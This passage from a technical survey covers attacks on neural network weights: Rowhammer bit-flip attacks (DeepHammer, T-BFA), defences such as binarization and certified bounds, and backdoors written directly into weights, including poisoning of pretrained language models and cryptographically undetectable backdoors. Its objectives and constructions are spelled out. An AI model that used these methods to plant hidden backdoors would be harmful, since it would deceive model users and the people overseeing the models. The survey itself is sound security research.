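Using fewer bits per weight made no clear difference, which may be because shortening the weights removes only the low bits, where flips are harmless. Flipping the top bit still moves a weight by $2^{N-1}\Delta$. By the formula for $\Delta$, that is 1.01 times the layer's largest weight with 8 bits, 1.03 times with 6 and 1.14 times with 4.

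The location of the flipped bits mattered in at least one network design. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer alone reduced accuracy to 10.06 per cent, while 20 in the last layer alone left it at 84.61 per cent. Rakin's explanation is that later layers amplify early errors. This explanation may not hold generally, since the flips in ResNets were spread more evenly across the layers.

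Rakin expected progressive bit search to make a network's output random at worst, because the altered weights process all pictures alike. Input attacks can push accuracy lower, to nearly zero, because the attacker can tailor a change to each picture.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) reran the search on six small and medium-sized networks. Four fell to chance accuracy after 6 to 19 bit flips. On the other two, the search stopped when accuracy on the attacker's own sample reached chance, leaving accuracy on other examples slightly above chance.

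### DeepHammer: the attack in real memory

Progressive bit search assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. A memory page has 32,768 bit positions, and Rowhammer can flip a chosen bit only if its position in the page matches that of a weak memory cell that flips in the right direction. Yao and colleagues built this restriction into the search and ran the resulting attack on real machines.

The search starts from the list of weak cells that templating produces. In each round, the attacker takes several high-gradient bits from every layer, tests how much each flip would reduce accuracy, and ranks the bits from most to least damaging. The attacker then adds the highest-ranked bit that matches an unused weak cell to the chain of planned flips. The chain contains at most one flip per page of weights to keep placement feasible. A network has many workable chains, so an attacker whose memory doesn't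 suit one can try another.

Yao and colleagues found, to their surprise, that stray flips outside the chain partly undid the loss of accuracy, so the hammering had to be precise. Because a weak cell responds to the bits directly above and below it, their attack fills the neighbouring rows with a copy of the victim's data, but with the opposite value in the target bit's column. This strongly disturbs only the target cell.

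Memory controllers scramble data with a key that changes each time the computer restarts. A new key can reverse the direction of a recorded flip, but it doesn't move the weak cell. Templating all the memory again can take a few hours, so the attacker rechecks only the pages with weak cells in useful positions.

Yao and colleagues attacked 12 network designs for images and speech, and needed between 2 and 24 bit flips to reduce each one's accuracy to that of random guessing. The attack on the running network took a few minutes, not counting preparation. The attacker had no administrator privileges, but knew the weights, ran a program on the same machine as the victim and could read the victim's weight file, which is plausible when the victim uses a public model.

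The hardware made the attack easier, since the memory configurations Yao and colleagues describe use DDR3, an older type. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 modules of its successor, DDR4, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33. One gibibyte of memory has 262,144 pages, so at the median rate about nine of them would have a weak cell at any given position. On the least vulnerable module, the chance of finding even one such page is about 1 in 35, and the attacker needs one for every bit in the chain.

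Abumandour and colleagues also simulated both attacks on memory with 0.01 to 10 flippable bits per million. Plain progressive bit search, which chooses its bits before checking which ones the memory can flip, never reduced a network to chance accuracy at any of these rates. DeepHammer's search made many of its intended flips but still failed on all six networks at the lowest rate. The simulations were used to promote a rival attack and covered only memory with fewer flippable bits than the median module, so they provide little evidence about typical DDR4. But they show that DeepHammer's success depends heavily on the memory in the victim's machine.

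### From collapse to control

A network that suddenly guesses at random will attract attention. By 2020 the same group was using bit flips to produce particular wrong answers.

Targeted Bit Trojan, by Rakin, He and Fan, installs a backdoor that makes the network classify any image containing a trigger as one chosen class. Earlier backdoors of this kind required retraining the network or tampering with its supply chain, but this one needs only bit flips in the deployed copy. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) put the number of flips at about a hundred in *T-BFA*. When they ran the attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20, it took 199 flips, succeeded on 93.89 per cent of images and left clean accuracy at 82.03 per cent, compared with 91.9 per cent for their unmodified ResNet-20. The attack also requires altering the input, because the attacker has to put the trigger in the image.

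T-BFA does without the trigger. The attacker can send every image to one class, or send one source class to a target class and ignore what happens to the rest, or do the latter while preserving the other answers. For this stealthy version, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{source}}\,L\big(f(x;B),q\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\notin \text{source}}\,L\big(f(x;B),t\big)$$

where $q$ is the target class and $t$ the correct label of each remaining image. The search is progressive bit search turned round. Each round keeps the flip that gives the lowest loss.

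*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), the forerunner of Bai and colleagues' later attack, narrows the goal to a single unaltered image. It changes only the last-layer weights that feed two outputs, the image's correct class $s$ and the target class $t$. Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the scores of these classes after the attack, and $m$ the highest original score of any class except $s$. The loss for the chosen image is

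$$L_1=\max(m-p_t+\delta,\,0)+\max(p_s-m+\delta,\,0)$$

It reaches zero once the target class beats $m$ by the margin $\delta$ and the correct class falls below $m$ by the same margin. A further term $L_2$ measures errors on a small set of other images. With $b$ for the stored bits of those weights and $\hat b$ for the altered ones, the whole problem is

$$\min_{\hat b\in\{0,1\}^n} L_1(\hat b)+\lambda L_2(\hat b)\quad\text{with}\quad \|b-\hat b\|_2^2\le k$$

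For bits, the squared distance equals the number of flips, so $k$ is a firm budget.

This is an integer program, which is hard because the variables can't take values between 0 and 1. The paper uses geometry to avoid this restriction. The points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 are the corners of a cube, and they are the only points that lie both in the cube and on the sphere through its corners. The solver can therefore use continuous variables and alternate between moving towards the cube, moving towards the sphere and lowering the loss. Unlike a greedy search, it can revise an earlier choice. The paper reports that the procedure converged in practice but doesn't prove that it always does.

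| Attack on an 8-bit network | Images it redirects | Network | Mean flips | Attack success | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | all with the trigger | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 199 | 93.9% | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| T-BFA | all | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 32.6 | 99.8% | 69.2% | 0.2% |
| T-BFA | one class, others ignored | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 16.7 | 100% | 69.2% | 32.1% |
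| T-BFA, stealthy | one class, others protected | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 27.3 | 100% | 69.2% | 59.5% |
| Integer programming | one image | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.4 | 100% | 69.5% | 69.4% |

On ImageNet, the "stealthy" version of T-BFA lowered accuracy by ten points, which an operator who retested the network would notice, so the name is generous. The small MobileNet-V2 did worse, falling from 72 to 34 per cent. In these tests, Rakin and colleagues made the networks classify hens as geese and measured success on only 25 hen pictures. On CIFAR-10, the stealthy attack on ResNet-20 succeeded on at least 97 per cent of source images for every pair of classes, but accuracy afterwards ranged from 31.3 to 88.3 per cent depending on the pair. Rakin and colleagues use the 88.3 per cent result when they report that T-BFA needs 16 times fewer flips than Targeted Bit Trojan. The two attacks also have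 different aims, because Targeted Bit Trojan inserts a backdoor that works on images of any class.

The integer-programming attack is much stealthier, but its goal is far smaller. The same paper adapted older methods to redirect one image at a time in the same ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues' 2017 gradient descent attack always succeeded, with 18.54 flips on average, so the modest goal explains much of the low count. T-BFA's search needed 24.57 flips and succeeded for only 79.3 per cent of images. The advantage of integer programming also depends on the network. The attack needed 69.89 flips for an 8-bit VGG network on ImageNet, partly because VGG's layers are wider, according to the paper.

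The bits useful for controlling a network's output are at the opposite end of the network from those that wrecked VGG16. All the flips that stealthy T-BFA selected in ResNet-20 and VGG-11 were in the last layer, where the weights feed the class scores directly. Protecting that layer completely did not stop the attack, which still worked by flipping bits in other layers and needed fewer than 30 extra flips.

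Rakin and colleagues also tried T-BFA on a real computer with DDR3 memory. Two bit flips made a VGG-11 network classify 98.6 per cent of the images in one CIFAR-10 class as another class, and left its accuracy at 80.6 per cent. The hammering itself took less than 30 seconds.

### Binarized weights as the first defence

Rakin first tried to harden a network by training it while an attack flipped one bit in each batch, but this did not help. The network had about 93 million bits, so the attacker could always find others that the training had not covered.

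He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, changed the number format instead. A binarized network stores only the sign of each weight, in one bit, and typically multiplies it by a magnitude shared across the layer. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1.27 and its typical weight is about 0.1. In 8-bit form, flipping the top bit of a weight of 0.05 turns it into $-1.23$. In binarized form, with a shared magnitude of 0.1, a flip turns 0.1 into $-0.1$. The binarized format doesn't have to represent a few unusually large weights, so a flip can't make an ordinary weight that large. Every flip in a layer also changes a weight by the same amount, and the attacker has to accumulate many small changes.

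Training must account for the restriction from the start, because rounding a finished network to one bit would ruin it. He and colleagues report that progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to break a binarized ResNet-20, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. For ResNet-20, Abumandour and colleagues report a rise from 28 to 541 flips on average. The baseline of 28 is higher than the 7 to 17 flips needed in the original experiments on an 8-bit ResNet-20, perhaps because the later work used a separately trained network. Still, 541 precise flips would be far more than DeepHammer achieved.

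Binarizing the weights lowers accuracy. In Rakin and colleagues' tests, the binarized ResNet-20 scored 88.24 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.9 for the 8-bit version. Piece-wise clustering, a milder form that He and colleagues also proposed, keeps 8-bit weights but adds a training penalty that pushes them away from zero. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on the same network, but in the tests of the integer-programming attack it lowered an ImageNet ResNet's accuracy from 69.50 to 63.62 per cent. In those tests it raised the number of bits the attack flipped from about 7 to 51, but the attack's success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

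The figure of 541 flips reflects the search method more than the network. Rakin and colleagues ran T-BFA on the same kind of binarized ResNet-20 to make it assign every image to one class. This took 35.5 flips and also left accuracy at 10 per cent, the level of guessing. An attacker who only wants to ruin the network can use this version and need about 500 fewer flips. Binarization still helped, since the 8-bit network fell to the same attack after 5.2 flips, but it increased the number of flips needed about sevenfold, not nineteenfold. Using 2-bit weights in ResNet-20 gave about the same protection, requiring 37.6 flips, and kept accuracy before the attack at 90.3 per cent.

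Binarization also applies only to the weights. Biases and similar values stay at higher precision because reducing them to one bit would lower accuracy too much. Abumandour and colleagues designed their attack, CoarseHammer, to target these values.

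## The mathematics of worst-case weight changes, from 2020

Flip counts depend on the search that produced them, as with the binarized ResNet-20. From 2020, several groups therefore calculated the most harm that any weight change of a given size could do. Developers can use this figure to compare networks without relying on a particular search, and can train a network to reduce it.

### Estimating the worst case from the gradient

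Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. For a small weight change $v$,

$$L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+g\cdot v$$

where $g\cdot v$ multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may make any change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, is at most $r$. The product $g\cdot v$ equals $\|g\|\,\|v\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. It is largest when $v$ has the full length $r$ and points along the gradient, so

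$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+r\|g\|$$

Suppose the current loss is 0.20 and its gradient with respect to two weights is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. The worst change of length $r=0.01$ is then $(0.006, 0.008)$, which raises the loss to about 0.25. A change of the same length at right angles to the gradient, $(-0.008, 0.006)$, leaves the loss at about 0.20.

In a large network, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the average effect of a random change to $k$ weights, which is about $\sqrt{2/\pi k}$ of the effect of the worst change of the same length. ResNet-34 has about 21.8 million weights, so a random change has roughly 1/5,900 of the worst-case effect, and half the time it lowers the loss. The same geometry helps explain why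 random bit flips do so little.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes. Sun and colleagues prove that its error vanishes as the change shrinks, but they assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) near the trained weights, which is often not true of neural networks.

Their experiments limit how much each weight can change and, in some tests, how many weights can change. Under these limits, the first-order worst case moves the weights with the largest gradients by the full amount allowed. In the table, "unchanged" means a difference of less than 0.1.

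| Network and task | Original score | 100 random weights moved by 1 | 100 chosen weights moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 72.5% accuracy | unchanged | 0.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% accuracy | unchanged | unchanged |
| Transformer, German–English translation | 35.33 BLEU | 35.25 | 0.00 |
| Small feed-forward network, sentence parsing | 87.3% attachment score | 87.1% | 0.0% |
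| LSTM, language modelling | 4.25 log perplexity | unchanged | unchanged |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Three of the networks failed completely and two withstood the attack, although the LSTM also failed when the 100 weights were allowed to change by 100. Sun and colleagues reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy to 22.2 per cent by changing every weight by 0.001 in the harmful direction, but random changes of that size had no measurable effect.

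### Training against the worst change

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, used worst-case weight changes to defend against input attacks. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images altered by an attack, but it leaves a large gap between training and test results. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a network they trained this way correctly classified 84 per cent of attacked training images but only 43 per cent of attacked test images. The second figure is the network's robust accuracy.

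They noticed that this gap was smaller in networks with a flat loss surface, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from their trained values. They therefore trained for flatness directly by adding a second imagined attacker, who changes the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x_i';\theta+v),y_i\big)$$

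The inner maximisation alters each image separately. The outer one finds a single weight change $v$ that raises the average loss over all the altered images.

The limit on $v$ in each layer $l$ is proportional to the length of that layer's weights. With $\gamma=0.005$, a layer whose weights have length 50 may change by at most 0.25. A fixed limit would not suit every layer, because some have much larger weights than others. Its effect would also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, since multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output of a ReLU network the same.

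Each training step begins with the current weights and a batch of images. The algorithm takes ten small gradient steps to alter the images, keeping each within its limit. It then computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, moves every layer in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks any change that exceeds its layer's limit. This gives $v$. Finally, it computes the gradient at the shifted weights $\theta+v$ but applies the update to the original ones:

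$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+v)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the altered images and $\eta$ is the learning rate. One weight step per batch was enough, and the method added about 8 per cent to the training time.

Against input attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 52.79 to 55.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 53.36 to 59.12 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of input attacks, a larger CIFAR-10 network gained 1.4 points with ordinary adversarial training and 3.1 points with a variant called TRADES. Random weight changes had to be about 200 times larger than worst-case ones to flatten the loss surface as much, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

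*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of the gain to less overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training falls on test images while still rising on training images. The figures of Wu and colleagues support this. Their method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points at the end of training, but by only 2.6 points when each run is measured at its best. The 2022 paper also found that training against larger weight changes lowered robust accuracy. It attributes this to the network's limited capacity, more of which must go to resisting changes to the weights.

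### Flatness and sharpness-aware minimisation

The worst nearby loss is the current loss plus the most it can rise within the permitted distance:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}L(\theta+v)=L(\theta)+\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le r}L(\theta+v)-L(\theta)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the sharpness of the loss surface at $\theta$. Sharpness-aware minimisation (Foret and colleagues, 2021) trains on ordinary images to lower the whole sum. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, note that the method uses a linear approximation instead of solving the inner maximisation. It therefore minimises roughly $L(\theta)+r\|g\|$, by the first-order estimate, so it favours weights with a small gradient as well as a low loss.

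Where the gradient is zero, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is also zero, and the sharpness depends on the curvature of the loss surface. If the largest curvature in any direction is $\lambda$, the worst rise is about $\tfrac12r^2\lambda$, which is 0.5 for $\lambda=100$ and $r=0.1$. The expected rise from a random change of the same size depends on the average curvature over all directions. If that average is 0.01, the expected rise is only 0.00005. A network can therefore look flat in every random test and still have a few directions in which a small change raises the loss sharply.

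### Certified bounds

Gradient estimates can miss a worse change further from the current weights. A certified bound is a proof that no weight change within a stated limit can alter the network's answer for a particular input. According to Tsai and colleagues, Weng and colleagues published a method for finding such bounds in 2020, but using it in training requires an extra optimisation procedure and more computation. Tsai and colleagues derived a simpler bound.

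Their bound starts from the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class $i$ exceeds that of another class $j$. Suppose the attacker may change every weight in one layer by at most $\tau$. If the altered layer is not the last, the margin can shrink by no more than

$$\tau\,\|z\|_1\,\Big(\prod_m\|W_m\|\Big)\,\|w_i-w_j\|_1$$

where $z$ is the input to the altered layer, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. The product covers the layers between the altered layer and the last. For each of them, $\|W_m\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. If the margin over every other class exceeds this bound, the network's answer cannot change.

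Suppose a three-layer network classifies a handwritten digit whose pixel values add up to 100. If an attacker changes each first-layer weight by at most 0.001, each first-layer sum changes by at most 0.1, and ReLU cannot enlarge the error. If the absolute weights entering a second-layer neuron add up to at most 5, the error there is at most 0.5. If the absolute differences between the last-layer weights for any two classes add up to at most 4, the margin between those classes can shrink by at most 2. A digit with a margin of 3 over every other class is therefore safe from any such change to the first layer.

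Adding one more middle layer like the second would raise the bound to 10, and adding five such layers would raise it to 6,250. The true error usually grows much less, because the calculation assumes that every neuron reaches its worst case at the same time. Suppose one neuron computes $0.5a-0.5b$ and another computes $0.5a+0.5b$, and the attacker can change $a$ and $b$ by up to 0.1 each. The first neuron's sum changes by 0.1 only if $a$ and $b$ move in opposite directions, and the second's only if they move in the same direction. The bound allows both sums to change by 0.1 at once, though no one set of weight changes can do this, and the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer.

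Tsai and colleagues also used the bound in training, with one penalty on the possible loss of margin and another on the sums of absolute weights. They tested a four-layer network for handwritten digits by letting an attacker take 200 gradient steps on its weights. Its accuracy, averaged over a range of attack sizes, was about twice that of an ordinary network. Training on weights that the same attack had altered was not effective. Rakin's training against single bit flips failed in a similar way.

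Bounds that limit how much each weight can change can guarantee almost nothing about bit flips. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by slightly more than the size of the layer's largest weight, so a limit wide enough to allow this one flip also lets the attacker set every weight in the layer to zero. The bound must then cover that case too, in which a plain layered network gives the same answer for every input.

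A proof that assumes a limited number of flips can do better. In a fully connected layer, one flip changes only one neuron's sum. If the step size is 0.01 and the altered weight multiplies an input of 2, that sum changes by at most 2.56. A verifier can carry this error through the remaining layers, or test each possible flip in turn. Testing every combination of several flips is impractical, because the 93.5 million bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18 form more than $4\times10^{15}$ pairs.

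### Small changes that remove robustness to input attacks

A certificate for one image does not protect slightly different images. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2022, revised and published 2023), Yu, Wang and Gao exploited this with weight changes that preserve accuracy.

Small weight changes can provably leave a network's answer for one image unchanged while making it misclassify a slightly altered copy. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer. For an image $x$, the attacker picks a direction $u$ at right angles to it, so that $u\cdot x=0$, and adds or subtracts a small multiple $\kappa u$ in the weights entering each hidden neuron. The neurons' sums for $x$ don't change, so neither does the network's answer. But for the altered image $x+\epsilon u$, the weight change shifts each sum up or down by $\kappa\epsilon\,(u\cdot u)$. With $n$ input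 values, the attacker can choose $u$ so that $u\cdot u$ is at least $n-1$ even though no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\kappa=0.001$ each sum shifts by at least 0.096. The attacker chooses the signs so that every shift favours a wrong class, and if the layer is wide enough, the shifts together overcome the correct class's original lead.

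To do this for a whole dataset without affecting accuracy, the attacker needs directions at right angles to every ordinary image. The preprint assumes that such directions exist. They do for handwritten digits, because some edge pixels are always black, but colour photographs probably vary at least slightly in every direction. Under that assumption, at least half the images gain a misclassified neighbour within $\epsilon$. The preprint also proves that, under further conditions, the weights of a sufficiently deep network can be changed to make a gradient-based measure of robustness arbitrarily small while preserving accuracy. The 2023 version also proves that such changes exist when the limit applies to the number of altered parameters.

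To find such changes, the attack first adjusts the weights to raise the loss on altered images. It then lowers the ratio of the loss on ordinary images to the loss on altered ones. In both steps, it keeps each weight within a fixed percentage of its original value. The experiments used 500 images and networks that were already adversarially trained. The results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

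| Largest change to any weight | Clean accuracy, chosen change | Robust accuracy, chosen change | Clean accuracy, random change | Robust accuracy, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83% | 49% | 83.1% | 48.5% |
| 2% | 84% | 39% | 82.9% | 48.0% |
| 6% | 86% | 14% | 82.3% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 87% | 1% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Clean accuracy went up under the attack, probably because adversarial training had traded some of it for robustness. An operator who retested the network on ordinary images would think it had improved. On VGG-19, however, an attack with a 10 per cent limit cut both robust accuracy, from 45 to 8 per cent, and clean accuracy, from 80 to 77 per cent.

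Another version only swaps pairs of weights within a layer. Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs in 20 of ResNet-56's weight matrices reduced robust accuracy to 18 per cent and clean accuracy to 78 per cent. Each layer still contains the same numbers, so a check on the distribution of weight values would not detect the attack.

### Many small changes or one large one

Training a network to withstand small changes to all its weights may not protect it from a huge change to one of them. In a layer of a million weights with a typical size of 0.05, the weight vector has length 50. The limit of Wu and colleagues, with $\gamma=0.005$, allows a change of length 0.25, which moves each weight by 0.00025 if spread evenly. If the largest weight in the layer is 1.27, flipping the top bit of a single 8-bit weight moves it by 1.28, five times the limit. Thirteen such flips make a change of length 4.6, or 18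 times the limit. In 16-bit floating point, one bit flip can turn 0.75 into 49,152, a change nearly 200,000 times the limit.

Training does nothing to make the network perform well that far from its trained weights. Some flips, however, fall within the limit. For example, if the layer's largest weight were 0.2, flipping the top bit of a weight would change it by about 0.2, and training for flatness might help against that.

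The two limits also lead to different attacks. Under a Euclidean limit, the worst change is proportional to the gradient and usually spreads over many weights. If a million weights all have a gradient of 0.001, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly across them raises the loss by about 0.1, while moving one weight by 0.1 raises it by only 0.0001. Under a limit on the number of bit flips, each flip can move a weight as far as its number format allows, so the best targets combine a large gradient with a bit whose flip changes the weight by a large amount.

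Real gradients are much less even than in this example. In the ImageNet tests of Sun and colleagues, moving all 21.8 million weights by 0.001 is a change of length 4.7, and moving 100 chosen weights by 1 is a change of length 10. The second change destroyed the network, though it is only about twice as long and affects fewer than one weight in 200,000. A few weights must therefore matter far more than the rest, and a defence based only on the average weight will miss them.

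Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, try to defend against both kinds of change, along with coordinated changes to whole channels or layers. Their system, PARDEF, works on a trained network without retraining it. It first uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the network's channels without changing its outputs, then stores the weights in an error-correcting code. When the network runs, PARDEF adds some randomness and uses extra computation on uncertain predictions.

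Duan and colleagues report that attacks succeed less often against PARDEF than against earlier defences on three small-image datasets. The secret key should stop an attacker who has prepared a change on a public copy of the model, because the weights are no longer in the expected places. It should be less effective against the stronger attacker in their threat model, who can read the transformed weights and compute gradients on them. PARDEF protects the stored file until the system loads it, so it does not cover Rowhammer flips in a running model.

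## Backdoors written directly into weights, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who can replace a model file can change as many weights as they like. They usually want a backdoor, because people stop using a model that plainly fails. Attacks that flip individual bits have to make fewer changes. Targeted Bit Trojan installs a backdoor with roughly 80 to 200 bit flips, depending on the network, and the later OneFlip attack does it with one.

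The more familiar way to install a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that contain the trigger and a false label, and the victim creates the backdoor by training on them. This attacker does not edit the weights directly, but needs access to the data before training and cannot choose the resulting weights. An attacker who edits weights works on a finished model and can set values that no ordinary training run would produce. Some attackers combine the two methods by fine-tuning a finished model on poisoned examples and publishing only the altered weights, so the victim cannot inspect the data.

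### Retraining a finished model within a limit

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg and colleagues combined the methods in this way and limited how far each weight could move. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\theta'$ the altered ones, $T$ the trigger and $y_T$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\sum_x\Big[L\big(f(x+T;\theta'),y_T\big)+\lambda L\big(f(x;\theta'),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad|\theta'_i-\theta_i|\le\epsilon$$

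The first term rewards the chosen label when the trigger is present, and the second rewards agreement with the original model when the trigger is absent. Because the second term uses the original model's answers instead of the correct labels, the altered model should repeat even the original's mistakes. Raising $\lambda$ preserves ordinary behaviour better but weakens the backdoor.

The attack starts from the trained weights and continues training on every original training example plus a copy with the trigger added. After each gradient step, if a weight has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the attack sets it to the nearest value within that limit.

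Garg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a black 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner, and the chosen label was "dog". They measured success on all test images, including dogs, so a network without a backdoor scores about 10 per cent.

| Network | Accuracy before | Success, $\epsilon=0.002$ | Accuracy after | Success, $\epsilon=0.005$ | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.5% | 18.1% | 86.8% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
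| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 36.8% | 88.3% | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.3% | 75.4% | 89.3% | 99.9% | 92.0% |

The larger networks were easier to attack, perhaps because small changes to more weights can add up to a larger total change. Although the change to each weight was tiny, the total change in ResNet-56 with $\epsilon=0.005$ was 5.65 per cent of the length of the weight vector, about 11 times the limit that Wu and colleagues set for each layer in training.

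A tight limit on the weight changes also lowered clean accuracy more than a loose one. In a classifier of film reviews with an original accuracy of 80.0 per cent, the attack succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time under a limit of 0.01 and reduced accuracy to 75.8 per cent. Under a limit of 0.1, it succeeded 100 per cent of the time and accuracy was 78.9 per cent. The looser limit is therefore better for an attacker who only has to pass an accuracy test. A tight limit would make the changes harder to notice for someone comparing the weights with the original, but an exact comparison reveals any change. Garg and colleagues argue that small changes could pass for rounding errors from a move to different hardware or a different number format. That works only if the defender can't repeat the conversion on a trusted copy.

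### Surviving the victim's own fine-tuning

People who download a pre-trained model often fine-tune it for their own task, which might overwrite a backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that backdoors in pre-trained language models can persist through fine-tuning and affect the victim's task, according to *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026). Garg and colleagues, whose own attack used the original training data, note that Kurita and colleagues could instead use a dataset for a similar task from a different domain, without the victim's data, as long as the size of the weight change was not limited.

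Gradients explain when fine-tuning erases a backdoor. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and $g_f$ the gradient of the victim's fine-tuning loss. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_f$, so it changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_f$$

If $g_b=(0.3,0.4)$ and $g_f=(0.4,-0.5)$, the inner product is $-0.08$ and each fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor a little. If $g_f=(0.4,-0.3)$, the inner product is zero and fine-tuning doesn't affect the backdoor, to first order. An attacker who can guess the victim's task can estimate $g_f$ in advance and prefer weights for which the two goals don't conflict. Choosing a rare word as the trigger also helps. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, and fine-tuning on text that never contains the trigger barely changes the trigger's numbers.

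### Building a trigger detector by hand

An attacker can also write a backdoor without any training. Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of an image, where black pixels have the value 0 and white ones 1. The attacker takes one neuron in the first layer, gives it a weight of 1 on each of the nine corner pixels and 0 on the rest, and sets its bias to $-8.5$. When the whole square is present, the sum is $9-8.5=0.5$. If any of the nine pixels is black, the sum is at most $-0.5$, and ReLU turns it into zero. An outgoing weight of 100 from this neuron to the chosen class's score then adds 50 when the square is present and nothing otherwise.

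An attacker who repurposes a neuron for a backdoor loses whatever that neuron did before. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because many neurons contribute little to the output, which is also why developers can prune a network. In a deeper network, the backdoor signal must also pass through later layers without fading or disturbing other results, so the attacker has to change more weights.

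In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, the first author of *Terminal Brain Damage*, worked with Carlini and Kurakin to develop attacks that write backdoors directly into weights, and demonstrated them on several designs of image classifier. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare earlier attacks in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) and report that this work checked ordinary inputs but not inputs that nearly match the trigger. If the trigger is a white square, for example, a backdoor that also responds to half the square, or to any bright corner, is easier for a user to discover by accident.

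### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains a model for a customer chooses every weight. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether the customer could find a backdoor in such a model. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The dishonest supplier keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

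The definition of an undetectable backdoor uses three procedures. Honest training produces a classifier $h$. Dishonest training produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. An activation procedure uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

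Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for each of two kinds of undetectability, which differ in what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability covers a tester who can submit inputs and read the answers, while white-box undetectability covers a tester who has every weight and the training data.

The first theorem requires only that one-way functions exist, a condition most of cryptography already depends on. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If they exist, every training procedure has a dishonest version whose backdoor cannot be detected by querying the model.

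The construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check it. The supplier adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. If only one in $2^{128}$ possible values is a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

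Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker, so someone who reads the weights may well notice it. That reader still can't trigger the backdoor, because the network contains only the public key. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the reader make new ones either, a property the paper calls non-replicability.

The second theorem is about inspection and covers a narrower class of networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the supplier draws at random and never trains:

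$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

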